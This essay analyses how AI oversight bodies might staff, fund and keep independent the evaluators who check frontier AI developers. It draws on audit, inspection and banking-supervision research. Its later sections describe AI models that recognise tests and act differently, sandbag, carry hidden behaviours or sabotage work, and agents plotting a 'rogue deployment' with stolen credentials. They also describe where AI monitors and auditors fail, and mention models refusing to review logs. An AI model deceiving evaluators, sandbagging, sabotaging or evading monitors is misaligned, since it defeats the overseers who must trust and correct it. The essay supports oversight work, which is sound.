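Workplace inspectors, like bank supervisors, tend to go where there is already trouble, so ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can give very inaccurate results (*OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary*, 2014). But California's workplace safety agency chose some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these randomly chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have chosen but didn't.

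Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment, wages or sales, or made a business more likely to close. This is about as good as evidence on inspections gets, but it covers only the effect of an inspection on the workplace inspected. It doesn't measure whether the possibility of inspection improves safety at other workplaces, because both groups knew that an inspector might come.

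The results from California and Gujarat are compatible. Random inspections can do some good almost anywhere if most workplaces have a few hazards that are easy to fix, but they do less good if most of the harm comes from a few extreme cases that a random sample seldom reaches. AI risk probably resembles the pollution problem more closely, with a handful of assessments accounting for most of the danger. That favours targeting checks to prevent harm, with enough random checks to test whether the targeting works.

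PCAOB inspections provide some evidence that checking a sample of work can influence work outside the sample. In *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, Defond and Lennox found that when inspectors reported more deficiencies in a firm's audits of internal controls (the procedures companies use to keep their accounts accurate), the firm's auditors became more willing to tell clients that their controls were inadequate. They compared changes within firms over time, so the result isn't simply due to some firms being stricter than others.

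The PCAOB's latest results are harder to interpret. The share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency fell from 38% in 2024 to 23% in 2025, and from 20% to 8% at the Big Four. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been 14% to 17%.

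Either the audits got much better or the inspections got more lenient. The post leans towards the second explanation. It notes that the government had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget and staff, and that the four reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas the year before they all had the same date. It calls this explanation speculation because the law keeps the process confidential. Logothetis says the PCAOB is trying to identify what produced the results.

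Outsiders can't tell whether k or d fell in the sampling formula. The PCAOB could settle much of the argument by having independent inspectors repeat some of the 2025 inspections. An AI oversight body should plan for the same dispute, because the politicians it answers to and the companies will both be pleased when the number of faults found goes down.

Logothetis also wants to change what inspectors look at. In June, he said at a USC conference that the PCAOB draws a "non-statistical sample" of audits and infers too much from it about a firm's quality control. He would inspect the control system itself and use individual audits to corroborate the findings. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Plans Overhaul of Audit Inspections to Protect Investors* quotes his comparison with the FAA, which he says checks an airline's maintenance records and processes instead of picking 30 or 55 aircraft.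 But some records at United made incomplete inspections look complete, which makes the FAA comparison less reassuring.

A discussion draft by PCAOB staff, which the board has not approved, suggests that inspectors review 10 to 25 randomly chosen audits a year at a large firm with lower risks and 25 to 60 at one with higher risks, plus some targeted ones. At the lower-risk firm, inspectors could rely on some of the firm's own tests of its controls if they repeated a few of them. Even if ten random reviews found no faults, the fault rate could still be as high as about 26%, so inspectors who reviewed only ten would have to base their confidence almost entirely on their view of the control system.

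AI developers have control systems too, such as procedures for approving a test or keeping its logs, and checking these systems could save evaluators a lot of time. But a developer can follow its testing procedure perfectly and still miss a dangerous ability if nobody yet knows how to test for it.

### Where sampling fails for AI

The formulas assume that faults occur independently, but if one team runs all of a developer's tests, a single mistake could spoil all 40 of that developer's assessments. A random sample of 60 from the 240 assessments will almost certainly include at least one of the 40, and a single good check could expose the problem. But if evaluators rerun the tests with the developer's own software, they will reproduce the mistake in every affected assessment they check. The chance of detection then depends on whether their method can reveal the fault at all, and the number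 of checks hardly matters.

The rule of three fails for the same reason, since 60 checks that share a blind spot provide little more evidence than one. A few re-performances with independently built tests would provide more evidence than dozens of reruns, but each would take more than 400 hours, at least the first time.

Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it, which Apollo Research gives as one of its reasons for embedding evaluators. The audit teams that worked harder on files they expected inspectors to pick created a similar problem, but inspectors could get round it by picking other files. If a model behaves well whenever it is tested, every test in the sample gives the same false result, whether the developer or the evaluator runs it. Evaluators would have to sample something else, such as logs of the model's ordinary work inside the company, where it has less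 reason to behave as if it were being tested. These logs would help only if the evaluators chose them after the work was done.

The last difficulty is with harms so large that even one would be unacceptable. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than one assessment in 1,000 hides a catastrophic fault would take about 3,000 clean checks. A body that re-performed all 240 assessments every year would need twelve and a half years, and the models would have changed many times before it finished. Penalties can't solve this problem either, because a fine wouldn't undo a catastrophe and a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company could gain $1 billion from a dangerous release and pay at most $2 billion afterwards, the chance of detection would have to be above 50% to deter it.

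## Keeping evaluators independent of the company they check

The sampling formulas assume that evaluators report every fault they recognise. In practice they may leave one out, or describe it so mildly that nobody acts. If evaluators recognise 80% of the faults in the assessments they check but report only half of those, the detection rate is 40%. The oversight body would have to check twice as many assessments to make up for this.

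Capture means that an overseer drifts towards the interests or outlook of those it oversees, and this can happen without a bribe or even a conscious decision. An evaluator who likes the company's engineers, needs their cooperation and might want to work with them one day can sincerely conclude that a doubtful result is good enough.

### How capture happens and how it would show

| Route to capture | What the evaluator has to lose or gain | Possible sign in the evaluator's record |
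|---|---|---|
| Payment by the company | The next contract | Many results just inside the limit, and milder findings about clients than about other companies |
| Dependence on access | Future access to models and staff | Fewer requests for material after a refusal, and harsher findings once access has ended |
| Hope of a job | A better-paid position | Milder findings by staff who later join the company |
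| Shared outlook | Nothing in particular | Few challenges to the company's assumptions, and a jump in findings when a new team arrives |
| Political pressure on a public body | Budget, promotion or the job itself | Findings that change, or never appear, after senior officials see them |

All these signs have innocent explanations. For instance, findings can become milder because the company has improved. An oversight body can tell the difference only if it keeps records from the start, including every request the company refused and every draft finding that someone softened or removed, with the reason. Each entry takes a few minutes to write.

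### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on payment comes from Gujarat, the Indian state where extra random inspections did little to reduce pollution. Since 1996, many industrial plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons each year and reports the results to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement at about half of 473 plants over two years.

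The researchers assigned auditors to these plants at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the repeat readings. Pay ranged from 35,000 rupees per audit for the least accurate quarter of auditors up to 52,500.

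At the other plants, which still chose and paid their own auditors, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. These plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. Some auditors were apparently not taking all the measurements they reported.

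Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. The plants also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest plants cut it most, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports and act on them. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, whereas most AI evaluators have no regulator with such powers to act on their reports.

The same audit firms behaved differently depending on who hired them. In the second year, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both arrangements at once, and Duflo and colleagues still found the improvement when they compared each firm's work under one arrangement with its work under the other. An AI oversight body therefore may not need to find unusually principled evaluators if it can change how they are chosen and paid.

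The experiment can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every plant in the new scheme got all of it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without random assignment, for example, a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor business, and without backchecks, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor.

Backchecks would be feasible for an AI oversight body. Repeating a fifth of all the checks in the base example would take 6,240 hours a year, or seven more evaluators on top of 33. But AI evaluations are harder to replicate than measurements of a plant's pollution, which a second person can take with the same equipment ten days later. Two competent evaluators can get different results from the same AI model because one is better at bringing out its abilities. Paying evaluators a bonus for matching the backcheck could therefore penalize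 the better one. It would be safer to investigate both results when they differ widely.

### Strict and lenient examiners at the same bank

State and federal examiners take turns rating many smaller American banks, 12 or 18 months apart and on the same scale. Because the schedule is fixed, a bank can't arrange to see the more lenient examiner in a bad year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare state and federal examiners between 1996 and 2010.

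Federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades but only 45% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which probably leaves the most room for judgement. Banks also reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners, without slowing their lending.

State examiners were especially lenient when local unemployment was high, which suggests that they wanted to protect the local economy. They were also more lenient where their agencies had less money and weaker staff. An understaffed evaluator can therefore look much like a captured one, so a planner who finds an evaluator too lenient should check the evaluator's workload before concluding that it favors the company.

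Leniency seems to have done harm. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, though a weak local economy could cause both the leniency and the failures. The comparison of individual banks is more convincing. A bank was 40% more likely to end up in severe distress later when the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider.

Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that "revolving doors", the movement of staff between regulators and banks, explained the state examiners' leniency. This doesn't settle whether hoping for a job at a bank makes examiners more lenient. In the 2012 working paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues concluded that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. Because the study compared whole agencies, it could also have missed a few examiners who went easy on a future employer.

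The hope of a job at the company could, in principle, make an evaluator stricter, since a company that wants to fix its safety tests has reason to hire the person who found the most wrong with them. But a company that wants to avoid criticism would prefer someone who had been lenient. An oversight body could look for signs of such leniency by tracking where its evaluators go and having someone reread the last few reports each of them wrote about a new employer. That would take a few days per departure and wouldn't stop anyone from changing jobs.

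### Groupthink at the New York Fed

Embedded evaluators are the most likely to come to share the company's outlook, since they may spend more time with its staff than with their own colleagues. In 1997 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York hired David Beim, a finance professor, to suggest improvements to its bank examinations. He recommended that examiners spend more time understanding the banks' businesses and monitor the banks continuously instead of examining them once a year.

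Beim investigated the New York Fed again in 2009, after the financial crisis. PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014) reports that Beim's team could ask anyone any question and felt free to be blunt because its report was supposed to stay internal. The team's report described a culture of groupthink in which managers relied on consensus.

The Beim report had no comparison group, so it can't show how much better a less conformist New York Fed would have supervised its banks. It does suggest that adding examiners may not help much if they must reach consensus before an objection goes to the bank. An AI oversight body could let any evaluator add a signed dissent to a report, and let managers respond to the dissent but not remove it. It could also follow Beim's method by paying an outsider to interview its staff in confidence every few years.

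Concern about regulatory capture continued after the crisis. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reports that the Government Accountability Office later examined a seven-year-old Fed programme for supervising the largest banks and concluded that the Fed should do more to prevent capture there. The office criticised the Fed's board for having no system to identify and manage such risks within its own organisation.

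### The small world of AI evaluators

AI companies and their evaluators hire from the same small group of people. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, which METR examined, is married to Paul Christiano. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, though a METR spokesperson said he did so after the investigation had ended. Around the same time, an Anthropic employee left to work at METR.

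AI evaluation is a small field, and one person, Christiano, has had ties to a developer, its main private evaluator and its government evaluator. According to *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded. He and METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had both worked at OpenAI. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, the government unit now called CAISI.

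None of this shows that anyone softened a finding. AI companies and safety officials told Axios, which published Curi's article, that the field has always been close-knit and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to judging its models. They have a point, since faults are hardest to recognise in work that few outsiders have done. But some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the top companies, and an evaluator they distrust will struggle to get anyone to act on its findings.

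Curi reports that METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers. If it keeps to this, METR avoids the financial dependence that did the damage in Gujarat. But it still depends on companies for access, and its staff may be influenced by friendships with company employees or the prospect of future jobs there. METR's public criticism of Anthropic's August Risk Report is some evidence that these pressures haven't silenced it, although outsiders can't know what METR decided not to publish.

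To deal with personal ties, a body could bar evaluators from checking any company where they or a close relative had worked or held a financial interest in the past two years. This would exclude fewer people than a ban on hiring from AI companies, since someone who had just left one of six developers could still check the other five. The rule would be harder to follow in a speciality with only two or three people. In that case, the body could publish the conflict and have someone from another organisation repeat part of the work.

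### CAISSI and the White House

Public evaluators depend on politicians, though they don't depend on AI companies for income. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISSI.

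A White House official explained the move by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. The informal reporting arrangement that two former officials described in November is harder to check than a formal transfer, because there may be no document showing who can change a finding.

Critics quoted by ABC News worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the unit more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, in which case CAISSI might have the budget to test more models but less freedom to report what it finds.

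State bank examiners went easy on banks when the local economy was weak, apparently without bribes or job offers. An administration that wants the United States to lead in AI has a similar reason to dislike a finding that would delay an American model. In October, President Trump named an AI czar to coordinate federal efforts to maintain that lead.

Political pressure can also make an evaluator too strict with a company the government dislikes. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) says in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. If so, developers have as much reason as the public to want CAISSI's findings on record before any official acts on them.

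The simplest protection would be for CAISSI to publish a summary of every evaluation on a fixed date, with only security-sensitive details removed. Outsiders could then compare its findings with those of METR or the UK AI Security Institute. CAISSI has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders can't tell whether the new reporting arrangement has changed anything.

### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

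Under both the White House accord and the Illinois law, each company hires its own auditor. This is close to the system that failed in Gujarat. Several proposals for the United States would change who chooses the evaluator, who pays, or who loses money if the evaluator is wrong.

Hadfield and Clark propose that governments license private regulators, which would compete for developers' business. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the companies these regulators would oversee. ARI would start with government examiners and add private verifiers only once enough qualified ones exist. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit and fund auditors and assign them to audits. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance.

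| Proposal | Who chooses the evaluator | Where the money comes from | What should keep the evaluator honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer, directly | Government audits and the threat of losing the licence |
| ARI, final phase | The developer chooses one and the government assigns another | Developers, through a fund run by the regulator | Comparison of the two results, and government checks |
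| Federation of American Scientists | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in to a fee | Accreditation and neutral assignment |
| AI Frontiers | The insurer assesses the risk | The developer, through premiums | The insurer's own capital |

Licensed private regulators have advanced furthest in law. AI Frontiers reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that allows up to five verifiers. A California bill that would have shielded certified developers from some lawsuits failed this session.

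Hadfield and Clark expect these regulators to compete on cost and efficiency without lowering their standards, because each must achieve the outcomes the government sets or lose its licence. That could work for self-driving cars, one of their examples, since a government can count accidents. It is much less convincing for catastrophic risks, because a lenient regulator could attract customers for years, with a record that looked as good as a strict one's, before a disaster exposed it. For biological weapons, they would have a group of experts judge the regulators' methods instead, so the system would depend on how often those experts looked closely.

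Gujarat's auditors could also lose their certification for false reports, but that threat did not keep them honest. The threat would be even weaker if Connecticut approved only five verifiers, since revoking one licence could remove a fifth of the state's capacity.

ARI's more cautious plan caps the share of a verifier's income that can come from any one developer and restricts job moves between verifiers and developers. If the two verifiers reach markedly different conclusions, the regulator reviews the case. The research on banks supports using two evaluators at once. Agarwal and colleagues found that when state and federal examiners began taking turns instead of supervising a bank together, ratings became more lenient than at similar banks outside the scheme.

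Finding enough verifiers would be difficult. With six developers, five risk areas and two verifiers for each area, the final phase would require 60 appointments. A cap on the share of income a verifier gets from one client would also be hard to meet in such a small industry. A verifier with six equal clients gets about 17% of its income from each, so it could not meet a 15% cap without finding other customers. ARI concedes that no healthy market of verifiers exists today and would have the government do all the examining until one does, which makes political pressure the main risk in the early years. ARI's standing team of examiners would also follow the model of the Fed's supervision of the largest banks, where the Government Accountability Office found too little protection against capture.

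The clearinghouse comes closest to what worked in Gujarat, because it would take both the choice of auditor and the payment out of the company's hands. But the fee is voluntary, so the developer with the most to hide could stay out, and others could threaten to leave if the auditors became too strict. The Federation of American Scientists also acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, which is a problem for a clearinghouse under direct government oversight. Random assignment would also achieve little at first. Gujarat had at least 34 audit firms, but if only two organisations can test for biological risks, a developer can guess which one will be assigned.

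Insurers have a reason to assess developers strictly that doesn't depend on a regulator, since they lose money if they underestimate the danger. But an insurer's loss stops at the policy limit. If a developer has $1 billion of cover and an accident does $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears 2% of the cost. Raising the limit would help only while insurers could afford to pay. Insurers also have no long record of AI disasters from which to calculate premiums, and would have to hire evaluators from the same small group as everyone else. Insurance probably suits frequent, moderate harms better than the rare catastrophes that most frontier safety tests are about.

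The evidence from Gujarat favours a compulsory clearinghouse with backchecks. Until a law creates one, developers could pay into a common fund under multi-year contracts that bar them from withdrawing after a bad report. A board without developers' representatives could choose the evaluators.

### What rotation costs a small body

Moving evaluators to a different company every few years limits how attached they can become to any one of them. It also wastes some of what they have learned. If evaluators move every 24 months and need six months to learn a new company, they spend a quarter of their time learning. The number needed becomes:

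evaluators with rotation = evaluators without rotation ÷ (1 − months of learning / months at each company)

The base example needs 32.5 evaluators before rounding. Dividing by 0.75 gives 43.3, so the body would need 44 people instead of 33.

| Time at each company | Evaluators if learning takes 3 months | Evaluators if learning takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 44 | 65 |
| 2 years | 38 | 44 |
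| 3 years | 36 | 39 |
| 5 years | 35 | 37 |

These figures assume that evaluators do no checking while they learn. If they worked at half speed for the first six months, a two-year rotation would require 38 people. The comparison with no rotation also slightly overstates the extra staff that rotation requires, because some evaluators would leave anyway. The FDA lost 13% of its trial inspectors a year. At that rate, training each replacement for six months would use about 6.5% of capacity. AI companies also change so quickly that evaluators who stay have to keep relearning how the company works.

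Small teams have to stagger their rotations. If all six members of an embedded team left together, no outside evaluator would understand the company's systems for the next six months, while their replacements learned them. Replacing one person every four months avoids this gap and keeps an average of 4.5 experienced evaluators and 1.5 learners on the team. Specialists are harder to rotate. A body with three biologists would have to share them among six companies to give each company a new one every two years, and the companies would soon have met all three.

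Rotation also can't fix the other causes of capture. Gujarat already barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but each new firm still needed the plant to hire it. Rotation does provide a fresh opinion on the same company. If a new team finds many more faults in its first year than the old team did in its last, the body should ask why.

A small body could get much of that benefit with fewer extra staff. Evaluators who never work with the company could spend 40 hours reviewing each of the 60 re-performances, which would take 2.5 people. They wouldn't notice what the team on site had failed to write down, so the body might also rotate the six team leaders every two years, which would take about 1.5 more. Together these measures would add four people to the base example, compared with 11 for rotating everyone.

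## What internal auditors and AI tools can take over from evaluators

Backchecks, rotation and second readers would all require more than the 33 evaluators in the base example, and there may not be enough qualified people to hire. An oversight body could instead leave some checks to the company's own auditors, check less thoroughly where less is at stake, or have AI systems do some of the reading. Each of these saves hours but also gives evaluators something new to check.

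### Internal auditors at an AI company

Internal auditors are usually employees who check whether a company's controls work and report to its board, not to the managers they check. Large listed companies and banks normally have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a team could work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would propose a plan for the year, the board would approve it, and the auditors would be entitled to any information they needed. The White House accord already commits companies to having an internal team check their controls.

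The auditors could check the models, for example by assessing whether a test of dangerous abilities reflects how the model behaves. These checks cost the most and go out of date fastest. Checks on the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring, need fewer AI specialists because ordinary IT auditors already have most of the skills. Checks on how the company makes decisions are cheapest because they rely mainly on interviews and documents, but they can be misleading. For example, the credit-reporting company Equifax had written procedures for security incidents in 2017, when hackers exploited known flaws that it had not fixed.

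Internal auditors can read material that a company would hesitate to show outsiders. But the people who know enough to audit a frontier model may come from the company's safety team, and could be judging tests they recently helped design. Gomez and colleagues favour having an internal audit chief bring in outside specialists. Timing is also a problem. Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between audits.

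### What financial auditors check before relying on a client's staff

Financial auditors also have to decide how much they can rely on a client's internal auditors. The IIA, the professional association for internal auditors, explains that under the American standard AS 2605, an outside auditor who wants to use internal auditors' work must assess their competence and objectivity. Competence covers their training, experience and the quality of their records. Objectivity depends on whom they report to and whether they audit departments where they recently worked.

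The outside auditor must also test some of the internal auditors' work by re-examining the same items or similar ones. The outside auditor remains solely responsible for the final opinion, and has to do more of the work directly where a mistake would matter most or the answer depends on judgement. The standard dates from 2003, and the IIA wants the PCAOB to update it because internal auditors have since replaced the professional rules it refers to.

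If an AI oversight body applied these rules to the 60 re-performances in the base example, its evaluators would still do the 24 that concern each developer's most capable new model. Internal auditors would do the other 36. The evaluators would repeat nine of those and spend 40 hours reviewing each of the remaining 27. If the evaluators also spent 400 hours a year at each developer assessing its internal auditors, the body would need 25 people instead of 33.

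But the developers would need about 15 internal auditors to do the 36 re-performances, raising the total from 33 people to 40. Many of these people would come from the same small pool of experts, so the arrangement helps mainly if developers can retrain their own staff or hire people who wouldn't work for an outside body.

The nine repeated checks would be weak evidence in any single year. Even if all nine confirmed the internal auditors' results, as many as eight of the 36 could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. Evaluators still shouldn't drop these checks to save time, as the German banks that understated their own risks show.

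### How deep a check has to go

Evaluators can also save time by making some checks shallower, as long as nobody mistakes a shallow check for a deep one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
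|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query the model, read selected documents and interview key staff | Standard tests found no dangerous ability | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; also gets samples of logs and training data, decision records and a model without safeguards | The company ran its tests as described and followed its release procedure | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
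| AAL-3, high | Several years; can examine any system or decision | The company has not hidden a large training run | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; also gets tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and surprise inspections | The company is keeping its commitments, even if it had tried hard to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

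Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered the two higher levels infeasible in January 2026, but thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but they fit the staffing formula fairly well. At $250,000 per person per year, $1 million pays for four people, compared with 5.5 evaluators per developer in the base example.

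If the body audited all six developers at AAL-2 once a year, for $1 million each, the $6 million would pay for 24 people. If it audited only the two leading developers at AAL-2 and the other four at AAL-1, for about $450,000 each, the cost would fall to $3.8 million, or about 15 people. But it would need to notice when one of the other four caught up, and it couldn't rely on that developer's own tests, because the developer could get a lighter audit by scoring low.

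A deeper audit can support a stronger conclusion. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a project on AI agents working inside AI companies. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but that they couldn't hide a large one from an active company investigation. METR says its broad analysis and deep access let it state the second conclusion without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

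Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings expire automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example because the company has changed the model. This keeps readers from relying on outdated reports, but it creates more work because someone has to watch for changes and repeat the audit.

To find more auditors, Brundage and colleagues suggest creating an accreditation programme with separate endorsements for specialities such as biosecurity. They also suggest training graduate students and other academics to work on audits part-time, and teaming specialist evaluators with large professional services firms. People without accreditation could do limited technical work under an accredited lead auditor. Legal protection for auditors who act in good faith might also help, because a small firm may refuse to audit the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could ruin it.

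Academia is probably the most promising source of new evaluators, since many researchers already have the technical skills. But experienced evaluators would have to supervise them, as senior FDA inspectors do with new recruits. Students who hope to work at an AI company also have a reason to assess it leniently. Brundage and colleagues also warn that demanding more audits than the field can deliver encourages auditors to cut corners. They want regular public reports on how much auditing capacity exists.

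### What AI auditing tools can find

AI tools can read far more than any plausible number of evaluators. *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) describes METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, in which three people spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' work, containing as much text as 10,000 novels. At ten hours per novel, reading it all would take 100,000 hours, or about 104 evaluators working for a year. METR had AI agents analyse the material instead, using $400,000 of computing credits from OpenAI.

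The analysis agents made some strange mistakes. One did not make clear that an attacker's use of stolen credentials was malicious. Another suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", though this was a message board on which the misbehaving agents were plotting.

Researchers have tested such tools on AI models in which they had planted problems. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported in July 2025 that one agent found seven of ten planted behaviours. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it. An auditing agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional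 tool, a second AI system that generated many varied prompts for the model.

An attempt counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right, so a person would still have had to rule out up to nine wrong guesses. The results also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. With the best tool, the agent found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts when the model had learned it from documents describing it. The tool helped much less when the model had learned from examples and had the strongest training against confessing. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so newer agents may well do better.

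A person can sometimes quickly make up for a tool's weaknesses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. An Anthropic researcher who does similar audits before real releases then had two hours to work out which versions were which, and got all five right.

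The tool's overall report and scores singled out only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts correctly, but averaging thousands of results obscured that evidence. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. The result is encouraging, but Treutlein and colleagues had not trained the saboteurs to hide their actions, and few people have as much practice as the researcher who caught them.

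### Who reads the false alarms

Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested AI auditors on logs of agents' work, some of which METR's reviewers had labelled as misbehaviour. When set to wrongly flag 5% of logs without misbehaviour, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of agents cheating on a task and about 80% of cases of sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do.

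Most logs contain no misbehavior, so even a 5% false alarm rate produces many false alarms. The table applies Hall and Thompson's rates for sandbagging to 100,000 logs.

| Logs with sandbagging | Found | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 4,950 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 20 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 5,000 | 0.2% |

If each alarm took ten minutes to check, checking them all would take 830 to 960 hours, or most of one evaluator's year. Reading all 100,000 logs would take more than 17 evaluators, so the tool saves a lot of work. But it misses a fifth of the cases of misbehaviour, and a tired reader who has dismissed 60 false alarms in a row may dismiss a real one too. Hall and Thompson conclude that the tools are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case.

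*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method in which an AI judge scores each item and humans review enough of them to keep the share of unsafe items missed below a limit the evaluators choose. The limit covers only what a human reviewer would recognise as unsafe, so the method can't make up for evaluators who don't know what to look for.

A tool's error rate can also change when the models it judges change. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) compared fixed AI judges' verdicts on different coding agents' work with the results of running the code. The more capable the agent, the more often the judges accepted code that failed when run. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that two OpenAI models recorded far fewer safety problems in conversations with voice assistants than human raters did. The two models' error rates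 would have to be measured against human judgement before anyone could rely on their counts. Remeasuring a tool's errors for 24 new models, at 40 hours each, would occupy one evaluator for a year.

AI tools can check both the models and the tests used on them. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) applied an AI auditor to 168 benchmarks, including some that measure safety. A few evaluators could hardly examine that many by hand, and a list of suspect benchmarks would help them decide which of a developer's tests to rerun.

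### Whether AI makes headcount unimportant

In the base example, good AI tools could cut the number of people needed to oversee the whole industry from 33 to 19, a large reduction but still more than a handful. This assumes that running tests and reading logs takes 250 of the 400 hours in a re-performance, and that AI tools take over all of it. Evaluators would still need the other 150 hours to decide whether the test measures the right thing, question the company and defend their findings, plus 30 hours to check the tools' work.

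But developers have the same tools and could use them to produce more models and tests. If the number of assessments doubled, the body would need 38 people even with the tools, more than it needed without them. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are already changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Newer models are also generally harder to monitor than older ones.

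An evaluator who uses the developer's own model depends on the thing under investigation. METR said that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. METR also said its methods would not have caught deliberate deception by its analysis agents. It had to ask OpenAI repeatedly for higher usage limits, which rose from 40 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) per minute to 400 million. A less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation by refusing to raise the limits.

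Another company's model might be more independent, but a developer is unlikely to want its confidential logs sent to a competitor. Evaluators could instead run a model with downloadable weights on the developer's premises. That model might be less capable, and *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites evidence that a reviewer's capability matters as much as its independence. A model may also refuse the task. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 both refused to review the logs when Hall and Thompson tried to test them as auditors, although a different prompt might have worked.

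A practical compromise would be to have the developer's model read everything and an outside model reread a random sample. Evaluators could also slip in old transcripts with known misbehaviour, without telling the developer which ones, to check whether both models found it. But even the best model can't settle some questions by reading logs. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that it was probably not underperforming on purpose. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to a checklist also gave METR confidence. No AI tool could have confirmed those answers without access to the company's records.

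### When to wait for an alarm

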